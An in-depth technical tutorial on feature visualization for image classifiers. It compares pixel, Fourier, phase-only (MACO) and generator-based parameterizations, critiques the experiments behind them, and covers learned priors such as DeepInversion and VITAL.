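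The setting name *decorrelate=True* can also mislead. The optimizer works on uncorrelated values, so the program has to restore the correlations when it makes the image. Computing a new matrix, for example for medical scans or satellite pictures, therefore requires the square root of the covariance, not its inverse. The answer in the thread takes the singular value decomposition C = USUᵀ and sets M = U√S, where the factor √S is easy to forget. *Feature visualisation More!*, a blog tutorial, finds its color mapping with a principal component analysis of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. The principal directions have length 1, so they rotate the colors without favoring brightness unless the program also multiplies them by √S.

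### A complete run

Lucid does not support TensorFlow 2, and its volunteer maintainers advise users to switch back to version 1, so most people will use an adaptation. The details below follow ryanholbrook's code, and Lucent's documentation gives the same starting deviation, decay power and color setting. The number of steps and the learning rate are the ones Olah and colleagues used for most of their images.

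```
f     = frequency of each wave, in cycles per pixel      # 224 x 113
scale = 224 / max(f, 1/224)
M     = color matrix / length of its longest column      # 3 x 3
z     = random complex numbers, deviation 0.01           # 3 x 224 x 113

repeat 2,560 times:
    image = inverse_fourier(z * scale) / 4               # 3 x 224 x 224
    image = sigmoid(M * image)                           # at every pixel
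    score = mean(channel(network(transform(image))))
    z     = adam_step(z, gradient of score, rate 0.05)
```

For each of the three color values, z holds 224 by 113 complex coefficients instead of 224 by 224. Pixels are real numbers, so the coefficient for a wave with u and v repeats is the complex conjugate of the coefficient for −u and −v, and storing half of the coefficients is enough. The 75,936 stored coefficients contain 151,872 real numbers, slightly more than the 150,528 color values in the image, because a few coefficients along the edges of the stored half are still redundant. For an image with an odd width, the program keeps one more column and crops a pixel at the end.

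The average color is the wave of frequency zero, so the scale uses a minimum frequency to avoid dividing by zero. This gives the average color the same scale as a wave that repeats once across the image. The factor 224 compensates for the inverse transform, which divides by the number of pixels. Nobody in the 2020 discussion could explain why Lucid divides M by the length of its longest column, but the division only makes all color changes about twice as large.

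The starting image is almost plain gray. Its Fourier coefficients have a standard deviation of 0.01, so its colors vary by well under 1% of the full range. This variation looks cloudy instead of grainy because it already has the 1/f spectrum. Adam's first step moves each coefficient by about 0.05, five times the starting deviation, so the initial noise affects the direction of the first steps but soon contributes little to the picture.

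The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + exp(−t)), turns any number t into a value between 0 and 1, so the image always has valid colors and needs no clipping. Its slope is 0.25 at mid-gray and falls to about 0.05 at a brightness of 0.95, so pixels that are almost black or white change more slowly than the others. The program then applies the random transformations described earlier and passes the result to the network. The finished picture is the sigmoid's output without these transformations.

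It is best to use the channel's values from before its activation function. Many networks use ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero and has a gradient of zero there, so the optimization cannot start if a channel gives negative values for a gray image. Mordvintsev's notebook and the Lucid tutorial take the values before the ReLU. Øygard instead replaced the network's ReLUs with leaky ones, which let a small part of negative values through, and reports no significant effect on the network's predictions.

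Similar programs can run for different numbers of steps. Lucid's tutorial uses 512 steps and ryanholbrook's code uses 500, about a fifth of the 2,560 in the 2017 article. The same learning rate also has different effects in different parameterizations. A rate of 0.05 on pixels changes each pixel value by about 0.05 per step, while on scaled coefficients the change in a wave depends on its frequency. In the code above, a wave that repeats k times across the image changes by about 0.025/k per step, measured before the color matrix and the sigmoid, if only the real part of its coefficient changes. Comparing the two parameterizations at one shared learning rate may therefore be unfair to one of them. Olah and colleagues acknowledge that such settings make a really fair comparison hard.

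### The same objective with different results

Mordvintsev, Pezzotti and colleagues (2018), in *Differentiable Image Parameterizations*, give four reasons why a parameterization can change the result:

- It can make the optimization easier, as preconditioning does.
- It can change the basins of attraction. The basin of a maximum is the set of starting points from which the optimizer ends up there, and a new parameterization can enlarge some basins and shrink others.
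- It can add constraints, if it covers only some of the possible images. A simple example is a parameterization that always makes the border black.
- It can describe an object other than a flat image, such as a 3D model that the program renders from a different angle at each step.

The scaled Fourier parameterization can still produce any image without perfectly black or white pixels, so only the first two reasons apply to it. Olah and colleagues asked in 2017 which of the two accounts for the better pictures, but left the question open. If the parameterization only makes the search faster, ordinary gradient ascent on pixels would eventually produce the same image. If it changes the basins of attraction, the two methods would end at different images however long they run.

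Two observations support the view that the parameterization only speeds up the optimization. Olah and colleagues observed that the results keep improving as the number of steps grows exponentially, so the optimization has not converged and is only moving very slowly. The Lucid tutorial optimized one channel of GoogLeNet for 512 steps with the default transformations, and the objective reached 809 with pixels and 1,191 with scaled Fourier coefficients and decorrelated colors. This 47% increase is what one would expect from a faster search, whereas a penalty normally lowers the objective. However, each setting was run only once, and the pixel version might have done better with another learning rate.

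Olah and colleagues found that the parameterization seems to reduce high-frequency patterns even with all other regularizers turned off. The Lucid notebook that reproduces the comparison uses 64-by-64-pixel images and up to 2,048 steps. It switches the Fourier scaling and the color matrix on and off together, so it does not show how much each contributes. The code has separate settings for them, so it would be easy to test one at a time.

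A toy problem from Mordvintsev and colleagues shows that changing the parameterization can lead to a different solution even when the objective stays the same. The optimizer has to choose x and y so that each minimizes (z² − 1)², which has its minima at 1 and −1, so there are four possible solutions. If it changes x and y separately, each goes to the nearer minimum. From x = 0.3 and y = −0.1, they end at 1 and −1. If instead x = u + w and y = v + w, and the optimizer changes u, v and w, then the gradient from x also changes the shared part w, which moves y. From the same start, the first step moves y up instead of down, and with small steps both numbers end at 1. The four solutions are still the same, but more starting points now lead to the ones where x and y have equal signs.

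This proves that the effect is possible but doesn't establish that it explains the images. The 2017 observation about high frequencies is also compatible with slow convergence. In the code above, with a steady gradient, a wave that repeats once across the image can reach a strength of 1 after 40 steps, while a wave that repeats 64 times needs all 2,560. A run that stops before converging can therefore look smooth because individual fine waves have had too little time to grow, even if they would eventually increase the objective. In that case, the number of steps acts as a regularizer, and a much longer run would bring back some of the noise.

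A direct test would take a finished image from the Fourier parameterization and continue optimizing its pixels with no other regularizer. If grain appears while the objective rises, the smooth image was not at a maximum, and its smoothness depended on the choice of steps. If the image stays smooth, it lies in the basin of a smooth maximum. The reverse experiment would start from a noisy pixel image and continue optimizing its Fourier coefficients. Until someone reports such tests for a range of networks, it is safest to assume that both effects occur, and papers should report the number of steps with an image's other settings.

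In practice, the answer affects how to use the method more than whether to use it. Olah and colleagues got their best images on GoogLeNet by combining the parameterization with random transformations, but this combination often fails on deeper networks.

### Style transfer on networks other than VGG

Style transfer, which repaints a photograph in the style of a painting, is a separate test of the parameterization. The program passes the photograph, the painting and the image being optimized through a classifier. The content part of the objective rewards activations that match the photograph's at each position. The style part compares the Gram matrices of the painting and the optimized image. A Gram matrix records how strongly each pair of channels is active together, summed over all positions, so it keeps the painting's textures and colors but not its layout.

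For years, almost everyone used the VGG family of networks for this, because other architectures gave poor results. Mordvintsev and colleagues list two existing explanations. VGG is very large, so it may retain information that other networks discard. It also shrinks the image less sharply, so it loses less spatial detail. They suspected another cause. Most modern vision networks have checkerboard patterns in their gradients, which could make the image hard to optimize.

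To test this, they replaced the pixels of the optimized image with scaled Fourier coefficients and decorrelated colors. GoogLeNet, which had not given attractive results before, then produced a convincing style transfer. The accompanying Lucid notebook combines a photograph of Big Ben with Van Gogh's *Starry Night*, using one layer for the content, five for the style and 512 steps. With ordinary pixels and the same random transformations, it was much harder to reach a good result. Without the parameterization or the transformations, an enlarged detail shows checkerboard artifacts.

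The notebook has no run that uses the parameterization without the transformations, so it doesn't show whether the parameterization alone would have been enough. Many style transfer implementations use no transformations, which may partly explain why they failed on other networks. The result also doesn't rule out that VGG's size or its gentler shrinking gives it an advantage. But GoogLeNet had the same weights in every run, so a lack of information in the network can't fully explain the earlier failures.

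The experiment also bears on the open question about preconditioning, because it suggests that an easier search accounts for much of the improvement, at least in style transfer. In feature visualization, a noisy image may score higher than a natural-looking one, so noise is not necessarily a failure of the search. The style transfer objective instead measures how well the image matches the activations of two real pictures, and a checkerboard that disturbs those activations makes the match worse. When the pixel version still ends with a checkerboard, the optimizer more likely got stuck or ran out of steps.

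## Fixing or narrowing the frequency spectrum for deep networks

The scaled Fourier parameterization slows the growth of fine waves but doesn't limit how strong they can become, and on some large networks they still dominate the image. Fel and colleagues measured this on a vision transformer, which combines information from all the patches of an image at every layer. They used the Fourier method to make ten images for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, then averaged the magnitude of each wave across all the images. The optimized images had far more energy at high frequencies than ImageNet's training photographs, averaged the same way. Fel and colleagues did not find this excess in older networks such as VGG.

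One suggestion is that favoring low frequencies stops working once a network is too deep. But the comparison behind it does not isolate depth, because vision transformers also differ from VGG in architecture and training. Whatever the cause, a practitioner can prevent excess high frequencies by fixing the magnitude of every frequency in advance or by excluding the highest frequencies from the image.

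### Optimizing only the phase

Fel and colleagues' method, magnitude-constrained optimization (MACO), fixes the strengths. It writes each Fourier coefficient as r · exp(iφ), where r is the magnitude and φ the phase, and then proceeds as follows:

1. Compute the Fourier transform of a large set of photographs, such as ImageNet, and average the magnitude of each wave. The program does this once and reuses the result, r, for every image.
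2. Choose starting values for the phases φ.
3. Build the image with the inverse Fourier transform of r · exp(iφ).
4. Add random noise of up to 0.1 to each pixel, cut out a random crop that covers about a quarter of the image on average, and resize it.
5. Pass the crop through the network, compute the gradient of the objective for φ, and change φ. The magnitudes stay as they are.
6. Go back to step 3, for 256 steps in all.

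The optimizer is NAdam, a variant of Adam, with a learning rate of 1.0, compared with 0.05 in the earlier Fourier program. The higher rate is reasonable because a phase is an angle, and a step of one radian moves a wave by only about a sixth of its cycle. The method has no penalty weight or frequency scaling to tune, and it optimizes half as many numbers. *VITAL* reports a running time of 23 to 28 seconds per image.

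A small phase change δ alters a wave of magnitude r by about r · δ, so broad waves, which have the largest magnitudes, still change the image most. In this respect MACO resembles Adam on scaled Fourier coefficients. But in MACO a wave can only move, and its magnitude stays fixed however long the optimization runs. The total contrast of the image is also fixed, because the sum of squared pixel values depends only on the magnitudes, so an L2 penalty is unnecessary.

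Fixing the spectrum also clutters the image, because a wave that has no influence on the chosen unit gets no gradient and keeps its starting phase and full natural strength. Fel and colleagues therefore add a transparency mask. Backpropagation already computes pixel gradients on the way to the phases, so the program averages these over the run and makes regions with small gradients transparent. According to *Feature Accentuation* (2024), which adapts the method to real photographs, MACO's original crops favor the center of the image. Central pixels therefore receive a gradient more often, so the mask probably reflects the cropping to some extent as well as the network.

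### Why phase carries the shapes

In 1981, Oppenheim and Lim combined the magnitudes of one photograph with the phases of another. People recognize the result as the photograph that supplied the phases, as Yıldırım (2026) recounts in *The Importance of Phase in Neural Representations*.

A single row of pixels is enough to see the reason. The sum

sin x + (1/3) sin 3x + (1/5) sin 5x + …

is a square wave, with flat stretches and sharp jumps between them. At each jump, all the waves cross zero together and in the same direction. Now shift every wave by a quarter of its own cycle and leave the strengths alone. The sum becomes cos x + (1/3) cos 3x + (1/5) cos 5x + …, which has narrow peaks and dips and no edges. The magnitudes determine how much fine and broad variation the row contains, while the phases determine whether the waves line up into an edge, and where.

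Classifiers may not treat photographs in the same way. Yıldırım repeated the swap on two small networks trained on 100 ImageNet classes. After a swap in the pixels, the prediction matched the photograph that supplied the phases only about 14% of the time, so a swap that leaves an image recognizable to a person can still confuse a classifier. A corresponding swap in the networks' hidden layers raised the rate to more than 70%.

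This does not refute MACO, which uses average magnitudes instead of those of one unrelated photograph, but it suggests a simple test to run before using MACO on a new network. The test replaces the magnitudes of a set of photographs with the average magnitudes, keeps their phases, and checks whether the network still classifies them correctly. If the network's accuracy drops sharply, MACO is restricting the search to images that it handles badly.

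### MACO against Fourier and pixel optimization

Fel and colleagues compared MACO with the Fourier method and with direct optimization of the pixels. They made 500 images per method, each for the logit of a different ImageNet class, on three networks: a standard vision transformer (ViT), a version that accepts different patch sizes (FlexiViT), and the convolutional ResNetV2. They left out methods with learned priors, which would score better by design. They used three measures:

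- The plausibility score is the distance between an optimized image and real photographs of its class, measured in the activations of a network's intermediate layers. Lower is better.
- The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), introduced earlier, compares the whole set with real images. Lower is better.
- The transferability score is the percentage of images that another classifier assigns to the intended class. Fel and colleagues used six other classifiers, and the table gives the average of their results.

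| Measure | Method | FlexiViT | ViT | ResNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | MACO | 1,473 | 1,097 | 1,248 |
| | Fourier | 1,815 | 1,817 | 1,837 |
| | Pixels | 1,866 | 1,920 | 1,933 |
| FID | MACO | 230.7 | 241.7 | 312.7 |
| | Fourier | 250.3 | 257.8 | 318.2 |
| | Pixels | 247.1 | 268.6 | 346.4 |
| Transfer | MACO | 81% | 64% | 91% |
| | Fourier | 40% | 40% | 38% |

The transfer results are the most convincing, for the same reason as with Plug-In Inversion. MACO did better than the Fourier method on all six classifiers for each of the three networks, though sometimes only slightly. For the ViT images, the margin ranged from 11 percentage points on MobileNet to 38 on EfficientNet.

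The FID results are much weaker. MACO improved on the Fourier method by 8% at most, and by under 2% on ResNetV2. All the values are also far higher than the 36.0 that Santurkar and colleagues obtained for images made with a robust classifier. The two experiments differ too much for an exact comparison, but none of the sets in the table is statistically close to photographs.

MACO used random crops and noise, while the other two methods used ten transformations from Lucid, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the parameterization. An ablation on FlexiViT, which removes MACO's components one after another, gives some idea of what each contributes. Its plausibility scores are on a different scale from those above, so they can only be compared within the table.

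| Setup | Plausibility | FID | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACO, complete | 571.7 | 211.0 | 5.12 |
| without the transparency mask | 617.9 | 208.1 | 5.05 |
| also without crops | 680.1 | 299.2 | 8.18 |
| also without noise | 707.3 | 324.5 | 11.7 |
| Fourier, complete | 673.3 | 259.0 | 3.22 |
| Fourier without transformations | 735.9 | 312.5 | 12.4 |

Removing the crops and the noise more than doubled the logit but made the images less plausible. Fel and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between the two is inherent, and that images close to real photographs do not necessarily maximize the logit. The pattern holds within each method but not between methods, because the complete Fourier method had a lower logit and less plausible images than MACO.

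In the last row for MACO, which used fixed magnitudes and nothing else, the plausibility score was only 4% better than that of the bare Fourier method, and the FID was slightly worse. Most of MACO's advantage on this network therefore appeared only when crops and noise were added. Fel and colleagues infer that the Fourier method benefits less from transformations, but the two methods used different ones. Running the Fourier method with MACO's crops and noise would show how much the fixed magnitudes matter.

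### Do the images help people predict the network?

Fel and colleagues also ran an online study using a prediction task from earlier feature visualization research. Participants saw two copies of a photograph, each with a square covering a different part, and had to choose the copy that activated a given unit more strongly. One group saw four Fourier images of the unit as a guide. Two other groups saw MACO images, one with the transparency mask and one without, and a control group saw no visualizations. Each person completed 57 trials covering 19 classes on VGG16, ResNet50 and a ViT.

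The first version of the task was too easy. In a pilot with 42 people, even the control group chose correctly in 83% of trials, because one of the squares often covered only background. For the main study, Fel and colleagues moved that square to another object or another part of the same object. They recruited 191 people and excluded 17 who performed significantly below chance, leaving 174.

Participants shown MACO images did significantly better than those shown Fourier images and those shown none. Compared with no images, unmasked MACO images raised the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.92, which multiplies the odds by about 2.5. Someone who would otherwise be right half the time would be right just over 70% of the time. The mask did not help, as the estimate for masked images was lower, at 0.69, though the two MACO groups did not differ significantly.

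The Fourier group did not differ significantly from the control group, but this does not show that Fourier images are useless. Subtracting the reported differences places the Fourier group about 0.26 above the control group, which would raise a 50% success rate to about 56%. A larger study might detect an effect of that size.

Fel and colleagues say that MACO helps people understand deeper models while the Fourier method does not, but their analysis supports this only on average over the three networks. They used a statistical model that assumes the same benefit for every network, because letting the benefit vary did not improve the fit. The analysis therefore gives no separate result for the ViT, which participants found the hardest network to predict overall. The study also tested only class outputs, such as "peacock" or "broccoli". A participant who recognized a peacock in the visualizations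 could pick the photograph with the visible peacock, but this strategy would not work for a channel that detects something without a name.

### Features that need an unnatural spectrum

The main limitation of the method, which Fel and colleagues acknowledge, is that realistic images do not necessarily explain a network. An image may have to depart from the natural spectrum to reveal something informative, such as a spurious feature.

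A channel that responds to stripes repeating every five pixels would be most activated by an image with these stripes from edge to edge, which has nearly all its energy in a few waves. Under the usual 1/f² law, all the waves with periods between 4 and 8 pixels, in every direction, hold only about an eighth of the variation in a 256 by 256 image. MACO can't increase that share, so the stripes have to be faint or confined to a small area. MACO would also give the winter and summer woods described earlier the same average spectrum, even though their actual spectra differ.

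An image with a natural spectrum can also still look unnatural. MACO's starting image has exactly the average magnitudes of ImageNet but random phases, and it looks like a cloud. The constraint ensures little more than a match to that average spectrum, although *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, which used MACO in December 2025 to visualize the neurons behind a classifier's decision, says that it keeps the image within the natural image distribution. *VITAL* found that MACO produced repetitive, hard-to-interpret patterns on a ResNet-50 and a large ViT.

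When a MACO image is unclear, it can help to continue the run with free magnitudes and record which frequencies grow. If the same narrow band of frequencies becomes much stronger from several starting points, the unit may be detecting a regular texture that the fixed spectrum had suppressed. If energy spreads across all the high frequencies, the constraint was more likely suppressing ordinary noise.

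### Starting from a real photograph

*Feature Accentuation* tests the same choice of parameterization in another setting. It starts from a photograph x₀ instead of noise and exaggerates what a unit responds to in it. The objective is

s(τ(x)) − λ · ‖a(τ(x)) − a(τ(x₀))‖

where τ is a random crop with added noise and a gives the activations of an early layer. The second term keeps the image similar to the photograph. Measuring similarity in pixels instead left faint patterns all over the background. They barely change any pixel value, but early filters respond to them strongly.

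On GoogLeNet, optimizing pixels again produced adversarial noise, while the Fourier method and MACO both produced visible, meaningful changes. MACO, which here used the photograph's own magnitudes, gave slightly noisier images with less contrast than the Fourier method. The paper describes MACO as over-constrained for this purpose and uses the Fourier method throughout.

A likely reason is that each wave extends over the whole picture, so adding an ear in one corner requires many waves to change in both strength and phase so that the changes cancel everywhere else. If only the phases can change, the cancellation is incomplete and the remainder disturbs the rest of the image. The comparison is based on example images from one fairly shallow network, and the paper still describes MACO as suitable for deeper ones. Still, the comparison shows that a constraint that helps on a ViT can make results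 worse on another network.

The paper also tested whether its images help people predict which of two similar crops activates a unit in GoogLeNet. Average accuracy was 58.4% with accentuated images, 55.9% with dataset examples and 50.3% with no explanation. The paper reports a significant advantage (p = 0.021), but this is hard to reconcile with standard errors of about 5 percentage points each. The images can also mislead. Accentuating the "school bus" logit in a photograph of an iguana adds bus-like features, although the network had detected nothing like a bus in it. The paper therefore recommends combining the accentuated image with a map of the regions that activated the unit in the original photograph.

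### From small images to large ones

An older approach limits the available frequencies by starting with a small image. DeepDream, which Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka presented in *Inceptionism* (2015), exaggerates the patterns that a layer responds to in a photograph. notebook.community's *Deep Dreams (with Caffe)*, a copy of Google's original notebook, works at four sizes, each 1.4 times as large as the one before:

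1. Shrink the photograph to the smallest size, about 36% of its full width.
2. Run ten steps of gradient ascent, with a random shift at each step.
3. Subtract the shrunken photograph from the result. The difference is the detail that the network has added.
4. Enlarge this detail and add it to the photograph at the next size.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 up to full size.

Adding the detail to a fresh copy of the photograph keeps the photograph sharp, since only the network's additions are enlarged. TensorFlow's *DeepDream* tutorial instead enlarges the whole image, using five sizes, each 1.3 times the previous one. It works at several sizes because, it says, a single size leads to noise, low resolution, and patterns that all have the same granularity.

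The last problem arises because a filter responds to patterns of a certain size in pixels. An eye that forms 40 pixels wide at the smallest of DeepDream's sizes is about 110 pixels wide in the final image, and later steps can add smaller patterns inside it. The effect on noise is more limited. A two-pixel ripple from the first stage survives as a ripple of five or six pixels, and the last stage can still add new ripples at the finest scale, though it has only ten steps to do so.

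Fort and Whitaker's method, described earlier, optimizes components of all sizes at once instead of one after the other. It neither fixes the spectrum nor excludes any wave, yet the power of its images falls off roughly as 1/f². A rough calculation suggests that the parameterization produces much of this by itself. As noted earlier, broad patterns grow faster through the coarse components than through single pixels. With plain gradient ascent, the factor for a component of r by r values is (224/r)², the number of pixels that each value controls. A wave with f repeats needs a component with at least 2f values per side. Adding the contributions of every size from 2f to 224 gives

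Σ (224/r)² ≈ 224²/(2f)

for waves well below the finest. The growth rate thus falls as 1/f. If the network's gradient were equally strong at all frequencies, the magnitudes would fall as 1/f too, and the power as 1/f². Fort and Whitaker's equations appear to include every size, and they did use plain gradient ascent. The natural spectrum of their images is therefore weak evidence about what CLIP has learned, and the recognizable scenes are much better evidence.

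### A hard cutoff in the TRIBE v2 study

Bladon and Bent removed the finest waves completely when they made images for TRIBE v2, the model of brain responses. Their program places a 64 by 64 grid of Fourier coefficients inside a 256 by 256 grid and sets the other coefficients to zero. A wave can then repeat at most 32 times along either side of the image, so the shortest period is 8 pixels. Only one-sixteenth of the coefficients remain, but under the 1/f² law they hold about three-quarters of the variation in a photograph. The sigmoid that follows can add back a little finer detail, mostly where the contrast is high.

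The image is also gray because the program averages the three color values before the inverse transform and gives red, green and blue the same value at every pixel. The loss contrasts the target region with the rest of the cortex and adds a small penalty on squared coefficients. Bladon and Bent describe this penalty as a guard against high-frequency texture, but it weights all coefficients equally, so the cutoff is the main reason the image lacks very fine grain.

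Images made with the same settings for seven brain regions broadly matched what neuroscientists know about most of them. Those for V1, the first visual area of the cortex, contained dense fields of small oriented edges, and those for V4, a later area, contained curves two to three times as large. Images for the motion area MT contained streaks like those in a long-exposure photograph, even though the program optimized a still image. Those for the area that responds to places contained only straight parallel lines, which Bladon and Bent decline to interpret further. The cutoff matters most for V1, because if the model's V1 responds best to edges finer than 8 pixels, these images cannot show it.

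In an earlier version without the fixed 64 by 64 limit, Bladon and Bent tried enlarging the grid in stages, from 64 to 128 to 256. They defined selectivity as the predicted activation of the target divided by the mean activation of the other regions. For the face area, selectivity was 3.59 when optimization started at full resolution and 13.33 with the staged schedule. They attribute the increase to the optimizer having to settle the broad structure before fine texture becomes available.

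However, the size of this improvement means little, because the predictions can be negative, which can bring the mean in the denominator close to zero. The same formula gives about 55 for the six other regions listed for the main face image, since their positive and negative values nearly cancel. With gray images, the schedule was not clearly better than staying at 64 by 64, and Bladon and Bent chose the simpler procedure.

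Bladon and Bent also compared gray and color images at the same resolution. The color image reached a predicted activation of 0.343 in the face area, against 0.339 for the gray one. It also had a pink and teal tint and a layer of fine texture over the face. They believe that the optimizer used the extra freedom to create adversarial patterns, and regard the gray result as the more faithful measure of the response to faces. The color image's appearance supports this view, but the activations hardly do, since tripling the number of free values raised the activation by only about 1%. Filtering out the texture and running the image through the model again would show how much of the activation depends on it.

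Even the gray image is far from an ordinary stimulus for the model. Its predicted activation of the face area was about four times that of a gray photograph of a real face, which gave 0.080. A line drawing gave 0.039. Bladon and Bent used only one photograph and one drawing and present the comparison as a rough indication. Other photographs might well score higher. But the result fits the general point that removing fine waves from the spectrum does not bring the activation into the normal range, because an optimizer can also exaggerate broad shapes.

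The clearest face did not reliably have the highest activation, either. Bladon and Bent therefore recommend choosing a representative image by looking at several runs, but this can favor whatever the researcher hopes to find. For example, their figure shows five images for each region, but they replaced one of the face-area images with the clearest face their program had ever produced. They disclose the replacement, and the other four images still contain facial features. Estimating how often the method yields a face requires counting the unselected runs.

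## Learned priors and the statistics of real images

Every penalty on an image amounts to a guess about which images are likely. A program that maximizes s(x) − λR(x) finds the same image as one that maximizes

exp(s(x)) · exp(−λR(x))

because the exponential function always rises with its argument. The second factor is large for images with a small penalty. It therefore acts as a prior, a probability distribution over images that the researcher assumes before looking at the network. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* interprets regularized feature visualization in general this way.

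The L2 penalty is a crude prior on images. Up to a constant, exp(−λ‖x‖²) is a Gaussian distribution in which every pixel varies independently, so a random image drawn from it looks like television static. Total variation favors neighboring pixels with similar values, but it does not capture the structure of objects such as faces or trees.

Photographs can supply a better prior. Some methods search only the images a trained generator can make. Others match the activations that photographs cause in the network under study, and others steer a diffusion model while it generates an image. The results are usually easier to recognize, but some of what makes them recognizable may come from the photographs rather than the network.

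### Searching inside a generator

A generator is a network that turns a list of numbers, called a code, into an image. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks via deep generator networks*, kept the weights of a generator G fixed and optimized its code z:

maximize s(G(z)) − λ‖z‖, with λ = 0.005

The gradient runs from the chosen unit back through the image and the generator to the code. The code has 4,096 values, while a color image of 227 by 227 pixels has over 150,000. The generator therefore cannot make most possible images, including nearly all noise.

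Dosovitskiy and Brox had trained this generator to reconstruct a photograph from the 4,096 activations it produces in the first fully connected layer of CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet. The training rewarded pixels close to the original, similar activations in CaffeNet, and images that a discriminator could not distinguish from photographs.

Nguyen and colleagues also tried generators for codes from other layers. Codes from convolutional layers gave repeated fragments, while codes from fully connected layers gave whole objects. They suggest that the fragments repeat because each value in a convolutional code affects only a small area, so the optimizer has to adjust each area without information about the whole picture, such as whether it shows one robin or four.

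Besides using the generator, Nguyen and colleagues kept every code value between zero and an upper limit of three standard deviations, based on the codes of real photographs. This improved the images substantially. Even with the generator, a code that no photograph would produce can evidently give a poor picture.

### Did the generator or the network draw the grass?

The main objection to learned priors, which *Feature Visualization* also raises, is that the prior's contribution is hard to distinguish from the network's. For example, the image for "lawn mower" contained grass, which Nguyen and colleagues take as a sign that the unit has learned to respond to grass. But the generator may have added the grass by itself, just as it might add a branch to an image of a bird.

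They tested the objection on three networks, each trained on 2,000 classes, made up of the 1,000 usual ImageNet classes and an altered copy of each. In the altered classes, they cut each photograph into quarters and shuffled the quarters for the first network, swapped the color channels for the second, and blurred the photographs for the third.

They then visualized all three networks with the same generator. Images for the ordinary classes often showed coherent objects in natural colors. Images for the altered classes showed cut-up objects, swapped colors or washed-out detail, depending on the network. So the generator had not imposed natural layout, color and sharpness on every image.

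Nguyen and colleagues also tested the effect of viewpoint. Images optimized for "school bus" rarely showed a whole bus, and only 2% of the training photographs showed one in a standard view. The researchers moved those photographs into a separate class and retrained the network. The images for the new class showed entire buses with wheels and windows. Four other classes gave similar results.

These experiments are good evidence that the images reflect broad properties of what a network has learned, but they do not show where the grass comes from. Finding out would require comparing two networks, one trained on lawn mowers in their usual surroundings and one trained on lawn mowers pasted onto random backgrounds. If images from the same generator contained grass for both networks, the grass would come from the generator.

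The generator also makes it hard to compare networks. Image quality fell when Nguyen and colleagues visualized GoogLeNet, and fell further for a ResNet-50, which differs more from CaffeNet. Either the generator works best with CaffeNet or the gradient deteriorates in deeper networks, and they could not tell which. Either way, a worse picture does not mean that the ResNet-50 has learned worse features. Training a new generator for every network would help, but it takes a lot of computation.

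### A learned gradient toward likely images

Searching for a code tends to produce the same picture from different random starts. For the class "cardoon", a thistle-like plant, every start led to a close-up of one plant on a green background. The result resembled the nine training photographs that most activated the unit, but other photographs of cardoons varied much more.

Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, replaced the search for one best image with a sampler. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an image given a class is proportional to p(x) · p(class | x), where p(x) is the probability of the image among photographs in general. Taking logarithms and gradients gives the update

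x ← x + ε₁ · ∂log p(x)/∂x + ε₂ · ∂log p(class | x)/∂x + noise

The ε₁ term moves the image toward photographs of any kind, and the ε₂ term moves it toward the class. The noise keeps the run moving from one image to another. Unregularized optimization leaves out the noise and sets ε₁ to zero. L2 decay also leaves out the noise, but it uses a Gaussian for p(x).

Nobody can write down p(x) for photographs, but a denoising autoencoder can estimate its gradient. This is a network trained to restore data after someone has added Gaussian noise with variance σ². If D(x) is its output, then for small σ

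∂log p(x)/∂x ≈ (D(x) − x) / σ²

To see why, suppose the data are single numbers drawn from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the noise has variance 0.01. The best estimate of the original value given a noisy value x is x/1.01, or about 0.990x. The formula then gives about −0.99x, close to the true gradient of −x. The correction points toward the more likely values near 0 and grows with distance from 0.

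When the method worked directly on pixels, the autoencoder modeled photographs poorly and the sampler moved slowly, so Nguyen and colleagues applied the same update to the generator's code instead. In their best version, the generator turns the code into an image, and AlexNet computes a new code from that image. This round trip replaces the denoiser, so the difference between the old and new codes gives the correction.

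The samples were clearly more varied than those of the plain code search. The results were sensitive to the settings, which were ε₁ = 0.00001 and ε₂ = 1, and larger values of ε₁ gave generic images instead of the chosen class. For a hidden unit that earlier work had identified as a face detector, the samples included human faces, dog faces and the windows of a house, a range that a single optimized image could hardly have shown.

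But a learned prior doesn't rule out adversarial images. When Nguyen and colleagues replaced the classifier with a captioning network, some images scored highly for the requested caption but were unrecognizable.

In 2015, Wei and colleagues proposed a simpler prior that needs no generator. According to *Feature Visualization*, their program compares patches of the optimized image with a database of patches from the training photographs and penalizes the distance to the nearest ones. This approximates a learned prior at least for colors. But each patch covers only a small area, so a dog with two heads would add little to the penalty if both had normal fur.

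### Using the network's own statistics

Another response to the objection is to take the prior from the network under study instead of from a second model. Many convolutional networks contain batch normalization layers, which keep the mean and variance of each channel steady during training. These layers store running averages of both values, so the trained network contains a summary of its responses to the training photographs.

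DeepInversion, which Hongxu Yin and colleagues published in 2020, uses this summary. It optimizes a batch of images for their classes and adds the penalty

Σₗ ( ‖μₗ(x) − μ̂ₗ‖ + ‖vₗ(x) − v̂ₗ‖ )

where μₗ and vₗ are the channel means and variances of the batch in layer l, and μ̂ₗ and v̂ₗ are the stored values. No photographs are necessary. The method doesn't work on networks without batch normalization, which include most vision transformers.

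Because a mean and a variance describe a channel's activations only roughly, *VITAL*, by Ada Görgün, Bernt Schiele and Jonas Fischer, matches their whole distribution. For a class, the method takes 50 random training photographs of that class as references. In each chosen layer, it sorts every channel's activations from lowest to highest and averages the sorted lists over the references. It then optimizes the generated image so that each channel's sorted activations match the averaged list, rank by rank.

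Suppose a channel has three positions, with activations of 3, 0 and 6 in one reference image and 8, 2 and 5 in another. Sorted, these are 0, 3, 6 and 2, 5, 8, which average to 1, 4, 7. Suppose the generated image has activations of 9, 1 and 2.

| Position | Activation now | Rank | Target | Activation minus target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 9 | highest | 7 | 2 |
| Middle | 1 | lowest | 1 | 0 |
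| Right | 2 | second | 4 | −2 |

The loss is the mean squared difference, (4 + 0 + 4)/3 ≈ 2.7. Its gradient lowers the left activation, leaves the middle one unchanged and raises the right one.

The example also shows how the method discourages repetition. If an eye pattern filled the whole image and all three activations were near 9, the targets would still be 1, 4 and 7, so the pattern would have to fade in at least some places. Matching only the mean and variance is a looser constraint, because 2.27, 2.27 and 7.46 have the same mean (4) and variance (6) as 1, 4 and 7.

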